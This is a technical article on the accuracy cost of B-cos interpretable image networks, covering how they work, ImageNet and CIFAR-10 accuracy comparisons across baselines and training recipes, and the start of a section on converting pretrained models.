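# The accuracy cost of B-cos networks and of converting pretrained models into them

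## What a B-cos network computes and how its accuracy is measured

A B-cos network is an image-recognition network designed to show, as a coloured picture, which parts of an image produced a given output. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced the idea in *B-cos Networks* (2022). They replaced the linear operation inside each layer of familiar architectures, such as the ResNet and the DenseNet, with a slightly different one called the B-cos transformation. This change affects what the network can compute and how it learns, so it may reduce accuracy.

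At first, B-cos networks had to be trained from random weights. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) then showed that an existing trained network can be modified and fine-tuned into a B-cos network. How much accuracy either method loses depends on the architecture, the training recipe and, to a surprising degree, the network used for comparison.

### The linear map inside an ordinary network

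An image network passes pixel values through a stack of layers. In an ordinary layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

For one fixed image x, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once that pattern of active and silent units is known, only multiplication and addition remain, and the whole network collapses to

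y(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

Here W(x) is a matrix with one row per class and one column per input value, and b(x) is the total contribution of the biases. Both change from image to image. For a ReLU network, W(x) is the gradient of the outputs with respect to the image, so software can compute it quickly.

Multiplying each pixel by its weight in the "dog" row of W(x) should show how much that pixel contributed to the "dog" logit. In practice the rows are hard to read, because ordinary training doesn't make the weights resemble the object. Arya and colleagues drew W(x) in colour for standard pretrained networks and found the pictures poorly interpretable.

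The contributions also do not sum to the output. For example, if a network has a single unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1) and the input is x = 1, the output is 1 but W(x)x is 2. The difference is the bias of −1, which does not come from any part of the input.

### The B-cos transformation

Leave the bias aside for a moment. An ordinary unit computes wᵀx, which equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. The B-cos transformation first scales the weight vector to length one, written ŵ, and then multiplies the result by a power of that cosine:

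B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

The designer fixes the exponent B before training, usually at B=2. At B=1, the extra factor equals 1 and the unit is an ordinary linear one with a unit-length weight. At larger B, the factor shrinks the output whenever the weight and the input point in different directions.

Suppose x = (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and w = (1, 0). Then ŵᵀx = 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the unit outputs 3 at B=1 and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 at B=2. If the weight instead points along x, as (0.6, 0.8) does, the cosine is 1 and the output is 5 at either value of B. Raising B from 1 to 2 therefore reduces the poorly aligned unit's output from 60% to 36% of the maximum and leaves the aligned unit's output unchanged. Making w longer does not change the output, so (10, 0) also gives 1.8 at B=2.

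The unit is still a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on x. In the example at B=2, the effective weight of the first unit is 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and (0.6, 0) times (3, 4) is 1.8. A whole layer is then a matrix of such rows, and a stack of layers is a product of matrices, which is again one matrix:

y(x) = W_L(a_L) · … · W_2(a_2) · W_1(x) · x = W(x)x

where a_2 to a_L are the inputs that reach the later layers. This single matrix is the linear summary W(x).

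The two units above, placed side by side, form a first layer that turns (3, 4) into (1.8, 5). A unit in the next layer with weight (0, 1) has a cosine of about 0.94 with (1.8, 5), so it outputs about 4.70. Multiplying the two layers' effective weights gives the row (0.565, 0.753), so the inputs contribute 0.565 × 3 = 1.69 and 0.753 × 4 = 3.01. These contributions sum to the full output of 4.70, a property called completeness.

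W(x) differs from the gradient of a B-cos network because the cosine factors also change when x changes. For the unit with w = (1, 0) at B=2, the gradient at (3, 4) is (0.984, −0.288), while the effective weight is (0.6, 0). Both vectors give 1.8 when multiplied by x, so completeness alone does not show that W(x) is the right decomposition. The reason to use W(x) is that it contains the weights the network actually applies to this image, though it does not show how the output would change if the image changed.

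Convolutions fit the scheme directly, because a convolution applies the same weights to many small patches. Attention layers, the core of a vision transformer (ViT), also fit, because they multiply their inputs by a matrix that itself depends on the inputs. Transformers break completeness in one place: they add a learned position code to each image patch, so part of the output comes from that code instead of the image. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* and reported that the position codes did not harm the explanations in their experiments.

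### Why training turns the weights towards the image

Completeness is of little use if the rows of W(x) look like noise. The B-cos transformation makes them readable by bounding each unit's output, which can never exceed the length of the unit's input and reaches that limit only when weight and input point the same way. A plain stack of such units reaches its maximum only when every unit in it does. Training for large outputs therefore rotates the weights towards the inputs they respond to, an effect known as alignment pressure.

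Böhle and colleagues trained with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This loss falls as the correct class's logit rises, and to raise that logit the weights have to align with patterns typical of the class. The more common softmax loss depends only on differences between logits, so a large logit does not by itself lower it.

A two-dimensional toy problem illustrates the result. A single unit must separate a red cluster of points from another cluster, whose position differs between two versions of the task. At B=1, the best weight describes the boundary between the clusters, so it changes when the other cluster moves, even if the red one doesn't. At high B, the best weight points toward the red cluster in both versions, so it becomes a kind of template that a person can look at.

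Alignment pressure does not guarantee that the picture of W(x) highlights the object. In 2023 Böhle and colleagues found that in some of their networks, the edges of the image added strongly to the logit of every class, and the object in the middle lowered the logits of the wrong classes. W(x) reflected this faithfully, so the pictures highlighted the borders. This happened because the loss also rewards strongly negative logits for wrong classes. Changing the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, made zero the best logit for a wrong class, and the pictures highlighted the objects instead.

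### Where accuracy could be lost

The same constraints are also a reason to expect lower accuracy. A B-cos unit can't respond strongly to a faint but informative detail, as an ordinary unit can by learning a large weight for it. If a patch holds a hundred equal values and the unit has a nonzero weight for only one of them, the cosine is 0.1, and at B=2 the output falls to a tenth of its linear value. This reduction compounds across the layers of a deep network. Böhle and colleagues saw signals decay to zero as they raised B, and had to multiply each layer's output by a fixed constant to make training work. Their 2023 networks mostly rely on normalisation layers, which rescale the signal between layers and restore some of the lost ability to amplify it.

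Removing biases also limits the network, because its units no longer have adjustable thresholds. A weight vector in a B-cos network must both separate classes and resemble the input, which rules out some solutions that an ordinary network could use.

The cosine factor is non-linear, so a B-cos network can model complicated relationships without ReLU. A plain nine-layer B-cos network with no activation functions and no normalisation reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. A ResNet-20, an ordinary network with 20 layers, reached 91.2% with the same data augmentation.

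Böhle and colleagues also varied B on CIFAR-10, in a version of the network where each unit computes two B-cos transformations and passes on the larger (the "MaxOut" design):

| B | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

On this small dataset, accuracy holds steady up to B=1.75 and then declines. It is 0.3 percentage points (pp) lower at B=2 than at B=1, and 1.1 pp lower at B=2.5. The explanations localised objects better at larger B, so raising B above 1.75 trades some accuracy for better localisation. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the method to networks that process graphs, still treats a loss of accuracy as typical of built-in interpretability and reports a small one.

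### Six colour channels and no biases

Ordinary networks receive three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each scaled here to between 0 and 1. B-cos networks receive six: [r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b].

One reason for using six input channels is that a black pixel in the ordinary RGB encoding is (0, 0, 0), so it contributes nothing to W(x)x whatever the weights are. A network that must produce large outputs therefore learns to rely on bright regions. With six channels, every pixel's values sum to 3, and a dark pixel carries as much signal as a bright one.

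The other reason for the six-channel encoding is that it lets the weights be drawn as a colour picture. Alignment pressure determines the direction of the weights at each pixel but not their length, so a colour can be recovered from them only if direction alone identifies it. With three channels, an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) has the same direction as pure red (1, 0, 0), whereas the six-channel encoding separates the two by about 48 degrees.

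To draw an explanation, Böhle and colleagues keep the pixels that contributed positively, scale each pair of weights (such as those for r and 1−r) to sum to 1, and read the result as a colour. Longer weight vectors appear more opaque. Standard pretrained networks take three channels, so conversion has to start by changing the first layer.

B-cos networks remove biases so that W(x) alone contains everything the model computed, according to *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025). This involves more than removing the bias terms of the linear layers. Normalisation layers also add a learned constant, and after training, batch normalisation subtracts a stored average that does not depend on the current image. B-cos convolutional networks remove both the constant and the subtraction.

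An explanation based on W(x) alone omits b(x), which can be large enough to decide a prediction. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to train B-cos networks that kept their biases, and measured how much of the gap between the top two classes came from b(x). With batch normalisation or instance normalisation (which rescales each channel of each image separately), the biases made up most of the gap for some models. With layer normalisation, which rescales each image as a whole, they contributed little. With position normalisation, which works on each location separately, they seemed to favour the runner-up.

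The only remaining constant is a fixed number added to every class's logit during training so that an empty input gives each class a probability of 1/C. Because the number is the same for every class, it cannot change the predicted class.

### Top-1 accuracy and the grid pointing game

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives the labelled class the highest score. Researchers conventionally test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so one percentage point is 500 images.

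A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 pp is close to a tie, because when Arya and colleagues converted each of twelve architectures three times, the results varied by at most 0.2 pp between runs. The papers also prepare test images differently. Böhle and colleagues used full images with the shorter side resized to 256 pixels, while Arya and colleagues cut a 224-pixel square from the centre. In their 2024 paper, Arya and colleagues compare their results with from-scratch accuracies that match the 2023 figures from Böhle and colleagues to the decimal, so that comparison may mix the two procedures.

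Researchers usually measure the quality of explanations with the localisation score from the grid pointing game (GridPG). They join several images of different classes into one grid and run the network on it. For each class in the grid, they compute the contribution map for that class's logit and record the share of positive contributions that falls on the correct image. Böhle and colleagues built 500 such grids from images that the network had classified correctly and with the highest confidence.

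A map that spreads its contributions evenly scores 1/9, or about 11%, on a 3×3 grid and 25% on a 2×2 grid. Convolutional networks are usually tested on the larger grid and transformers on the smaller one, so their scores are not directly comparable. A grid image is a far more unusual input for a transformer, whose attention spans the whole image at every layer, so testers slide the transformer across the grid in overlapping windows. They use the smaller grid because this takes a lot of computation. On 3×3 grids, Arya and colleagues measured about 21% for the linear summary of a standard ResNet-18 and about 87% for a B-cos version trained from scratch.

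GridPG is a favourable test because it uses only images that are easy for the network to classify. However, it penalises a faithful map if a neighbouring image contains a feature that raises the "dog" logit, because the map will show that feature and lose points. A high score means that the contributions are class-specific and correctly located, but it does not measure whether a person learns anything useful from the map.

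### Three meanings of "accuracy cost"

A claim that a B-cos network loses, say, one point needs a reference model, and there are three common candidates:

- the published standard model of the same architecture;
- a standard model given the same training budget;
- the particular pretrained model from which a conversion started.

The choice of baseline can determine whether conversion appears to lower or raise accuracy. Torchvision, a widely used library of image models, offers two sets of weights for the standard ResNet-50. The newer set, V2, comes from longer training with more augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Arya and colleagues converted the V2 model by fine-tuning it for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and obtained 77.3% accuracy.

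| Reference model (standard ResNet-50) | Its top-1 accuracy | Converted model's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, original V1 weights | 76.1% | +1.2 pp |
| V2 weights plus the same 90 epochs of fine-tuning, without B-cos layers | 77.7% | −0.4 pp |
| V2 weights as downloaded, the starting point | 80.9% | −3.6 pp |

All three differences are correct. Someone who already runs the V2 model and wants explanations from it would lose 3.6 pp of accuracy by converting it. The 0.4 pp difference comes closest to the effect of the B-cos changes, because both models had the same starting point and fine-tuning. The standard model also lost 3.2 pp under that fine-tuning recipe, so the recipe seems to cause most of the 3.6 pp loss. The 1.2 pp gain mainly reflects a better starting point than V1.

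"Same budget" here means the same number of epochs, but computing time can still differ. Böhle and colleagues observed that B-cos networks took up to 60% more time for training and inference than standard networks of equal size, though they expected better code to reduce this. Model size can also affect the comparison. Their B-cos DenseNet-121 with MaxOut reached 74.3% on ImageNet, 0.1 pp below the standard model's 74.4%, but had twice the parameters. A narrower version, about equal in size to the standard model, reached 73.2%, which is 1.2 pp below it.

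In the 2023 results, Böhle and colleagues compare B-cos convolutional networks with published accuracies, and B-cos transformers with standard models that they trained themselves under the same protocol. They also compare the convolutional networks with standard networks without biases, which favours B-cos. The B-cos ResNet-50 is 0.2 pp below the published model but 2.4 pp above the bias-free one. The bias-free comparison helps to separate the effect of the cosine factor from that of losing biases, but it is a poor guide for practitioners, who would have no reason to remove biases from a standard network.

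Papers on conversion often also compare the accuracy of a converted model with that of a B-cos model trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues found that converted models were 2.5 percentage points more accurate, averaged over their architectures. Because both models are B-cos networks, this difference measures the benefit of starting from pretrained weights.

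## Training B-cos networks from scratch: recipes and ImageNet accuracy

On ImageNet, a common convolutional network trained from scratch as a B-cos network usually scores about one percentage point lower than the published standard model. Small vision transformers lose far more, up to 10.3 percentage points, while the largest lose almost nothing. Nearly all these figures come from two rounds of experiments by Böhle and colleagues, in 2022 and 2023. The training recipe changed greatly between them, so a difference in accuracy can reflect the recipe as well as the B-cos layers.

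### Four networks without normalisation layers

In the 2022 experiments, Böhle and colleagues replaced every convolution and fully connected layer in torchvision's VGG-11, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3 with a B-cos version. They removed ReLU, max pooling and batch normalisation to keep W(x) exact and to avoid weakening the pressure on the weights to align with the input. As in the CIFAR-10 experiments, they replaced each unit with a MaxOut pair.

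To keep the signal from fading with depth, the B-cos networks multiplied each layer's output by s/√d, where d is the number of values a unit receives. The value of s, chosen by experiment, was 100 for the ResNet and the DenseNet, 200 for Inception and 1,000 for VGG. The networks also divided their final outputs by a constant, which ranged from 0.001 for the DenseNet to 10 for the ResNet. These values vary so widely that another architecture would probably need its own search.

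The rest of the recipe was ordinary. Training lasted 100 epochs with the widely used Adam optimiser and batches of 256 images. The learning rate started at 0.00025 and fell to a tenth of that after 60 epochs. RandAugment, a standard augmentation method, randomly distorted the training images.

| Architecture (2022) | Standard model | B-cos model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% | +0.6 pp |
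| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 pp |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% | −1.1 pp |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% | −1.9 pp |
| DenseNet-121, B-cos model trained for 200 epochs | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 pp |

In the last row, training took twice as long, with batches of 128 images and a smoother learning-rate schedule. These changes added 1.1 pp and closed the gap. The standard DenseNet was not trained this way, and it might have improved too. The row therefore shows that the B-cos network could improve on its 100-epoch result, but not that B-cos layers cause no loss of accuracy.

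MaxOut also complicates the comparison because it doubles the number of weights. Böhle and colleagues examined this by varying the growth factor of the DenseNet-121, which sets how many new channels each layer adds:

| Growth factor | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 6.8 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Accuracy of B-cos model (%) | 72.8 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 |

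The standard DenseNet-121 has a growth factor of 32 and 7.9 million parameters. A B-cos version with the same growth factor but no MaxOut is the same size and reaches 72.6%, 1.8 pp below the standard model. At equal size, MaxOut therefore adds about 0.6 pp. The full-width model's 74.3% is much closer to the 200-epoch result than to the 100-epoch one, so these models were probably trained for 200 epochs.

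### The 2023 recipe

In follow-up work, published as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024, Böhle and colleagues restored normalisation layers and dropped MaxOut from most networks. The normalisation layers have no bias terms, and their rescaling replaces the hand-set constants, so one recipe can work for many architectures.

The loss is binary cross-entropy with a fixed logit bias of log(1/(C−1)) for every class, where C is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes the bias is about −6.9, so an output of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.1%. The network has to output 6.9 to give a class a probability of 50%, and 11.5 to give it 99%. Confident predictions therefore require large outputs, which in turn require weights that align with their inputs. The 2022 ImageNet models used a bias of about −4.6, for a starting probability of 1%.

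The target for wrong classes matters as well. For binary cross-entropy, the gradient at each logit equals the predicted probability minus the target. In an untrained network whose outputs are all zero, the predicted probability is 0.001 for each of the C = 1,000 classes. The correct class then has a gradient of 0.001 − 1 = −0.999, which pushes its output up. If the targets for the 999 wrong classes are 0, each has a gradient of +0.001, which pushes its output down. These small gradients add up to 0.999, so the initial push towards evidence against the wrong classes is as strong in total as the push towards evidence for the right one. With targets of 1/C = 0.001, the gradient for each wrong class is zero, and only the push towards positive evidence remains.

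Böhle and colleagues also changed the gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update to keep training from diverging. The usual method caps the gradient at a fixed threshold. They noticed that B-cos networks tend to have much smaller gradients than standard networks, so a threshold that suits a standard network would be wrong for a B-cos network. They used adaptive gradient clipping instead, which compares the size of each gradient with the size of the weights it updates, so they didn't have to tune a threshold by hand.

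They trained convolutional networks with a short and a long version of the recipe:

| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 (100 for ResNeXt-50) | 600 |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 5 epochs of warm-up, then a smooth (cosine) decline to zero | the same |
| Batch size | 256, on 4 GPUs | 1,024, on 8 GPUs |
| Training image size | 224 pixels | 176 pixels |
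| Augmentation | random crops and horizontal flips | the same, plus MixUp, CutMix, random erasing, TrivialAugment and repeated augmentation |
| Weights used for testing | final weights | final weights or a running average of them, whichever scored higher |

MixUp blends two training images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another. TrivialAugment applies one random distortion per image, and repeated augmentation shows the network several differently distorted copies of each image. Choosing between the final and averaged weights gives the long version a slight advantage, because the choice was made on the same validation images used to report accuracy.

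### Convolutional networks after 90 epochs

Böhle and colleagues report the accuracy of each B-cos model and its distance from two standard models. One is the published torchvision model, and the other is a standard network that they trained without biases in its convolution and normalisation layers. Adding the reported differences back gives the accuracies of the standard models:

| Architecture | B-cos | Published standard | Difference | Standard without biases | Difference |
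|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 70.4% | −1.4 pp | 69.6% | −0.6 pp |
| ResNet-18 | 68.7% | 69.8% | −1.1 pp | 68.4% | +0.3 pp |
| ResNet-34 | 72.1% | 73.3% | −1.2 pp | 72.2% | −0.1 pp |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 76.1% | −0.2 pp | 73.5% | +2.4 pp |
| ResNet-101 | 76.3% | 77.4% | −1.1 pp | 70.1% | +6.2 pp |
| ResNet-152 | 76.6% | 78.3% | −1.7 pp | 73.4% | +3.2 pp |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | 74.4% | −0.8 pp | 73.4% | +0.2 pp |
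| DenseNet-161 | 76.6% | 77.1% | −0.5 pp | 71.4% | +5.2 pp |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.0% | 75.6% | −0.6 pp | 74.7% | +0.3 pp |
| DenseNet-201 | 75.6% | 76.9% | −1.3 pp | 75.3% | +0.3 pp |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | 77.6% | −2.0 pp | 75.0% | +0.6 pp |

Every B-cos network is less accurate than the corresponding published model, by 0.2 to 2.0 pp and by 1.1 pp on average. ResNet-50, the most popular of these architectures, has the smallest loss, so quoting it alone understates how much accuracy the method usually loses.

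The normalisation layers seem to have improved accuracy. The B-cos ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 71.7% in 2022 to 72.1%, and the DenseNet-121 reached 73.6%, compared with 72.6% for the 2022 version without MaxOut. The recipes also differ in other ways, so normalisation may not account for all of the improvement.

VGG-11 appears to contradict this, since it went from a gain of 0.6 pp in 2022 to a loss of 1.4 pp in 2023. Most of that swing comes from the standard model, whose accuracy is 69.0% in the first comparison and 70.4% in the second, while the B-cos model's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 69.0%. The standard model's accuracy likely differs because the 2022 comparison used torchvision's VGG-11 without batch normalisation and the 2023 comparison used the more accurate version with it. The baselines were probably chosen to match whether the B-cos network had normalisation layers.

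Depth also seems to help B-cos ResNets less than standard ones. Going from 50 to 152 layers raises the standard network's accuracy by 2.2 pp and the B-cos network's by 0.7 pp. One possible explanation is that the shrinking of poorly aligned signals compounds over many layers and normalisation only partly corrects it. The difference is much smaller for DenseNets, where going from 121 to 201 layers raises accuracy by 2.5 pp for the standard model and 2.0 pp for the B-cos model.

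Two details of the comparison probably favour the B-cos models. They were trained with a warm-up and a cosine learning-rate schedule, whereas the older torchvision models used a plainer recipe that lowers the learning rate in steps. The B-cos networks were also tested on full images, whereas torchvision tests on 224-pixel central crops. Convolutional networks trained on random crops often do slightly better on somewhat larger test images. Neither effect is likely to be large, but they matter when the loss is only 0.2 pp.

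### Do the missing biases explain the loss?

Böhle and colleagues observe that the accuracy gap between B-cos networks and standard models vanishes when the standard models also train without biases, which they describe as putting both on an equal footing. On that view, most of the accuracy loss comes from omitting biases to make the explanation complete, and little comes from the cosine factor.

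The 6.2 pp lead for B-cos on the ResNet-101 is the most striking but also the least convincing. Without biases, the standard ResNet-101 reaches 70.1%, which is 3.4 pp below the bias-free ResNet-50 and 2.1 pp below the bias-free ResNet-34. With biases, it beats both. A deeper network of the same family should be able to represent at least what a shallower one can, so a result this low suggests that the training run went badly. Without biases, the ResNet-152 also falls just short of the ResNet-50. The DenseNet-161 is the most accurate DenseNet with biases but the least accurate without them.

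The paper also states that biases improve accuracy only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.3 pp that the ResNet-101 lost without them. More plausibly, some deep networks became difficult to train without biases, and nobody adjusted the recipe for them. A practitioner would do so before drawing conclusions, for example by lowering the learning rate. The leads of 3.2 to 6.2 pp are therefore weak evidence of how good B-cos networks are. At most, they suggest that under this recipe a lack of biases harms B-cos networks less than ReLU networks.

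The argument is stronger without those three architectures. For the other eight, removing biases lowers the standard network's accuracy by 1.5 pp on average, and the full change to B-cos lowers it by 1.1 pp. In seven of the eight, the B-cos model and the bias-free model are within 0.6 pp of each other. So for ordinary convolutional networks, removing the biases alone lowers accuracy about as much as the whole B-cos design, which also removes them.

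Equal accuracy losses can still have different causes. A ReLU unit without a bias switches on and off at exactly zero, whereas a B-cos unit has no such switch and responds more strongly the better its input matches its weights. Removing biases may hurt ReLU units more than B-cos units, in which case the cosine factor would account for part of the B-cos loss. Retraining the B-cos ImageNet networks with their biases restored would separate the effect of the cosine factor from that of removing biases, but the 2023 experiments with biases used only CIFAR-10 and measured how much the biases contributed to predictions.

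The CIFAR-10 sweep of B in the previous section tests the cosine factor more directly, because its networks have no biases or normalisation layers and differ mainly in B. Accuracy falls by 0.3 pp from B=1 to B=2, a difference of 30 of the 10,000 test images that could easily be chance. It falls by 1.4 pp from B=1.25 to B=2.5. On this evidence, the exponent lowers accuracy only slightly at its usual value of 2, in line with the authors' explanation, and visibly at higher values.

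This may not fully carry over to larger datasets and deeper networks, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and tiny images, and nine layers leave little room for the shrinking to compound. Böhle and colleagues did not repeat the sweep on ImageNet in either round of experiments. They also adjusted the scaling of layer outputs and the final division for each value of B, so the networks differed in more than B. Their two papers give different scaling formulas for the same seven accuracies. At B=2, the multiplier is about 18 in the 2022 paper and about 89 in the 2023 paper, so the released code is worth checking before trying to reproduce the sweep.

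### Longer training and the ConvNeXt gap

The 600-epoch recipe produced the most accurate B-cos networks of the 2023 experiments:

| Architecture | B-cos | Published standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 80.9% | −1.4 pp |
| ResNet-152 | 80.2% | 82.3% | −2.1 pp |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | 82.5% | −5.0 pp |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 79.7% | 84.1% | −4.4 pp |

With long training, both B-cos ResNets gained 3.6 pp over their 90-epoch versions. (The paper's text gives 3.2 pp for the ResNet-152, but its tables list 76.6% and 80.2%.) The standard models gained more from their own long recipes, 4.8 pp for the ResNet-50 and 4.0 pp for the ResNet-152. As a result, the gap for the ResNet-50 widened from 0.2 pp between moderately trained networks to 1.4 pp between the best networks of each kind available in 2023.

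The long recipe also takes a lot of compute, since it passes through the data almost seven times as often as the short one, and each training step takes longer for a B-cos network than for a standard one. Starting from pretrained weights is appealing partly for this reason. Arya and colleagues often got more accurate B-cos models that way, with a fraction of the training compute.

ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that borrows several ideas from transformers, lost much more accuracy than the ResNets. Böhle and colleagues point out that ConvNeXt's inventors had carefully optimised its training protocol, and expect B-cos ConvNeXts to improve significantly with similar effort.

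Tuning in favour of the standard model can explain why a gap exists for both networks, but not why it is more than three times as wide for ConvNeXt-Tiny as for ResNet-50. A recipe tuned for one network is rarely the best one for another, and replacing the layers and removing the biases makes a ConvNeXt a different network. But Torchvision's developers also tuned the long recipe behind the standard ResNet-50's 80.9% on that network, and the B-cos version still came within 1.4 pp.

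The ranking of the architectures also changed. The standard ConvNeXt-Tiny is 1.6 pp more accurate than the similarly sized standard ResNet-50, but the B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny is 2.0 pp less accurate than the B-cos ResNet-50. The ranking also reverses for the larger pair. Whatever makes ConvNeXt better than a ResNet seems to be lost when its layers are converted.

One possible reason is that a ConvNeXt block has a single normalisation layer, whereas a ResNet-50 block has three. If B-cos networks depend on normalisation to restore signals that the cosine factor has shrunk, a ConvNeXt has fewer chances to do so. Another possible reason is that its large convolutions process one channel at a time, so the cosine there measures only how well a pattern matches within that channel. The 2023 experiments did not test either guess. The B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the lowest localisation score of all the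 authors' convolutional networks, which supports their view that training went less than ideally. If it had simply traded accuracy for alignment, its explanations should have been good.

For now, the 5.0 and 4.4 pp losses are best treated as real for this recipe, though better tuning might reduce them by an unknown amount. A team training a B-cos model from scratch has little reason to pick ConvNeXt, since a B-cos ResNet-50 is simpler and more accurate than a B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny.

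### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector called a token. Its attention layers pass information between tokens. In each layer, three linear projections turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's output. A fourth projection combines the results.

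Within the attention layers, Böhle and colleagues replaced only the output projection with a B-cos transformation. Of the options they tried, keeping the query, key and value projections linear worked best, perhaps because linear projections fit better with the softmax function that turns query-key matches into weights. They also replaced the fully connected layers between the attention layers with B-cos layers and kept the position embeddings.

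They followed an existing 90-epoch protocol for plain vision transformers, but used Adam instead of AdamW, which adds weight decay, because a B-cos layer scales its weights to length one anyway. Here too, they replaced standard gradient clipping with adaptive gradient clipping. The larger models diverged early in training until they lengthened the warm-up from 10,000 to 50,000 steps. They also halved the batch size from 1,024 to 512 for the plain ViT-B and both large models because of memory limits.

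Because the standard transformers trained under the same protocol, these comparisons are fairer than those with published convolutional networks. ViT_C stands for a transformer with four convolutional layers in front, which replace the direct cutting into patches:

| Size | ViT standard | ViT B-cos | Difference | ViT_C standard | ViT_C B-cos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | −10.3 pp | 72.6% | 67.3% | −5.3 pp |
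| Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | −5.2 pp | 75.7% | 74.5% | −1.2 pp |
| Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | −0.9 pp | 76.8% | 77.1% | +0.3 pp |
| Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | −0.7 pp | 77.9% | 77.8% | −0.1 pp |

The accuracy loss shrinks as the models grow, and the B-cos ViT_C models are level with their standard counterparts at the two larger sizes. However, the standard models improve little with size: from Small to Large, the standard ViT gains only 1.4 pp, while the B-cos ViT gains 5.9 pp. Large transformers need a lot of data or long training to perform well, and 90 epochs of ImageNet provide neither, which held the standard models back. With more data, the gap at the larger sizes might reopen, as it did for the ResNet-50 under longer training.

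Halving the batch size doubles the number of weight updates in the same 90 epochs, which could also have helped the B-cos models if their standard counterparts kept the larger batches. It can't be the main reason, though, because the ViT_C-Base trained with the full batch size and was still 0.3 pp ahead.

Böhle and colleagues report large accuracy losses for small transformers but don't explain them. Limited capacity is the obvious possible explanation. A B-cos weight vector has to resemble the patterns it detects, so a network with few such vectors can cover few patterns, while a larger network has some to spare. DenseNets with more parameters were more accurate, which is consistent with this explanation.

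But a small parameter count is not enough to cause a loss this large. The B-cos DenseNet-121 has roughly as many parameters as a tiny transformer and lost only 0.8 pp. The B-cos ResNet-18 lost 1.1 pp, less than the ResNet-152 did. Since these small convolutional networks lost little accuracy, the transformers' larger loss must have something to do with how they process images.

The convolutional stem halves the accuracy loss at the Tiny size and cuts it by three quarters at the Small size, which suggests that part of the loss comes from the plain ViT's first layer. That layer usually takes in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 1,536 values with six colour channels. Each of its B-cos units compares its weights with the whole patch and responds strongly only when the two are similar. Natural patches vary a great deal, and a tiny transformer has only about 192 of these units to match them, while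 a large one has about 1,024. A 3×3 convolution compares only 54 values at a time, so a modest set of edges and colour blobs can match most of its inputs. Later layers then combine these into larger patterns.

This hypothesis would explain why a convolutional stem and a wider model both help, and why small convolutional networks don't have the same trouble. One easy test would be to keep the patch layer of a tiny B-cos transformer linear and check whether the accuracy recovers. Whether or not the hypothesis is correct, anyone who trains a B-cos transformer from scratch should add the stem, which improved accuracy at every size, and should avoid the Tiny size.

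### Measurements from 2025

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) broadly agrees with the one-point estimate for accuracy but adds a warning about harder images. It tested 326 publicly available image models on nine measures of quality and compared twelve B-cos models with their standard counterparts. The B-cos models averaged 75% top-1 accuracy and the standard ones 77%. Because these averages are rounded, the unrounded difference could be anywhere between 1 and 3 pp, which fits the mix of losses in the 2023 tables. With only twelve models per group, the difference is not statistically significant (p between 0.1 and 0.2).

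Other differences were much clearer. On images with corruptions such as compression artefacts or altered contrast, the B-cos models kept 26% of their normal accuracy, while the standard models kept 58%. On sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings, the B-cos models kept 46% and the standard models 56%. The B-cos models' confidence also matched their accuracy less closely, with a calibration error more than three times as high. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the pressure to align weights with inputs may limit the functions the models can represent.

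The weakness of B-cos networks on corrupted images could come partly from the training recipe. In the same study, standard networks trained with newer recipes, which include a class-by-class loss and heavier augmentation, kept only 4 to 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images, against 50% for the same architectures with ordinary training. B-cos networks also use a class-by-class loss, but the twelve comparisons change the loss and the layers together, so they don't show which is responsible. The recipe is a weaker explanation for the calibration results, because two of the three newer recipes improved calibration. Whatever the cause, a B-cos model trained from scratch is likely to lose much more than one point of accuracy when images are often blurred or compressed.

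## Rewriting a pretrained classifier as an equivalent B-cos model

B-cosification first rewrites a pretrained network in B-cos form, keeping its logits the same for every image. It then makes the changes that alter the outputs and fine-tunes the network to recover from them.

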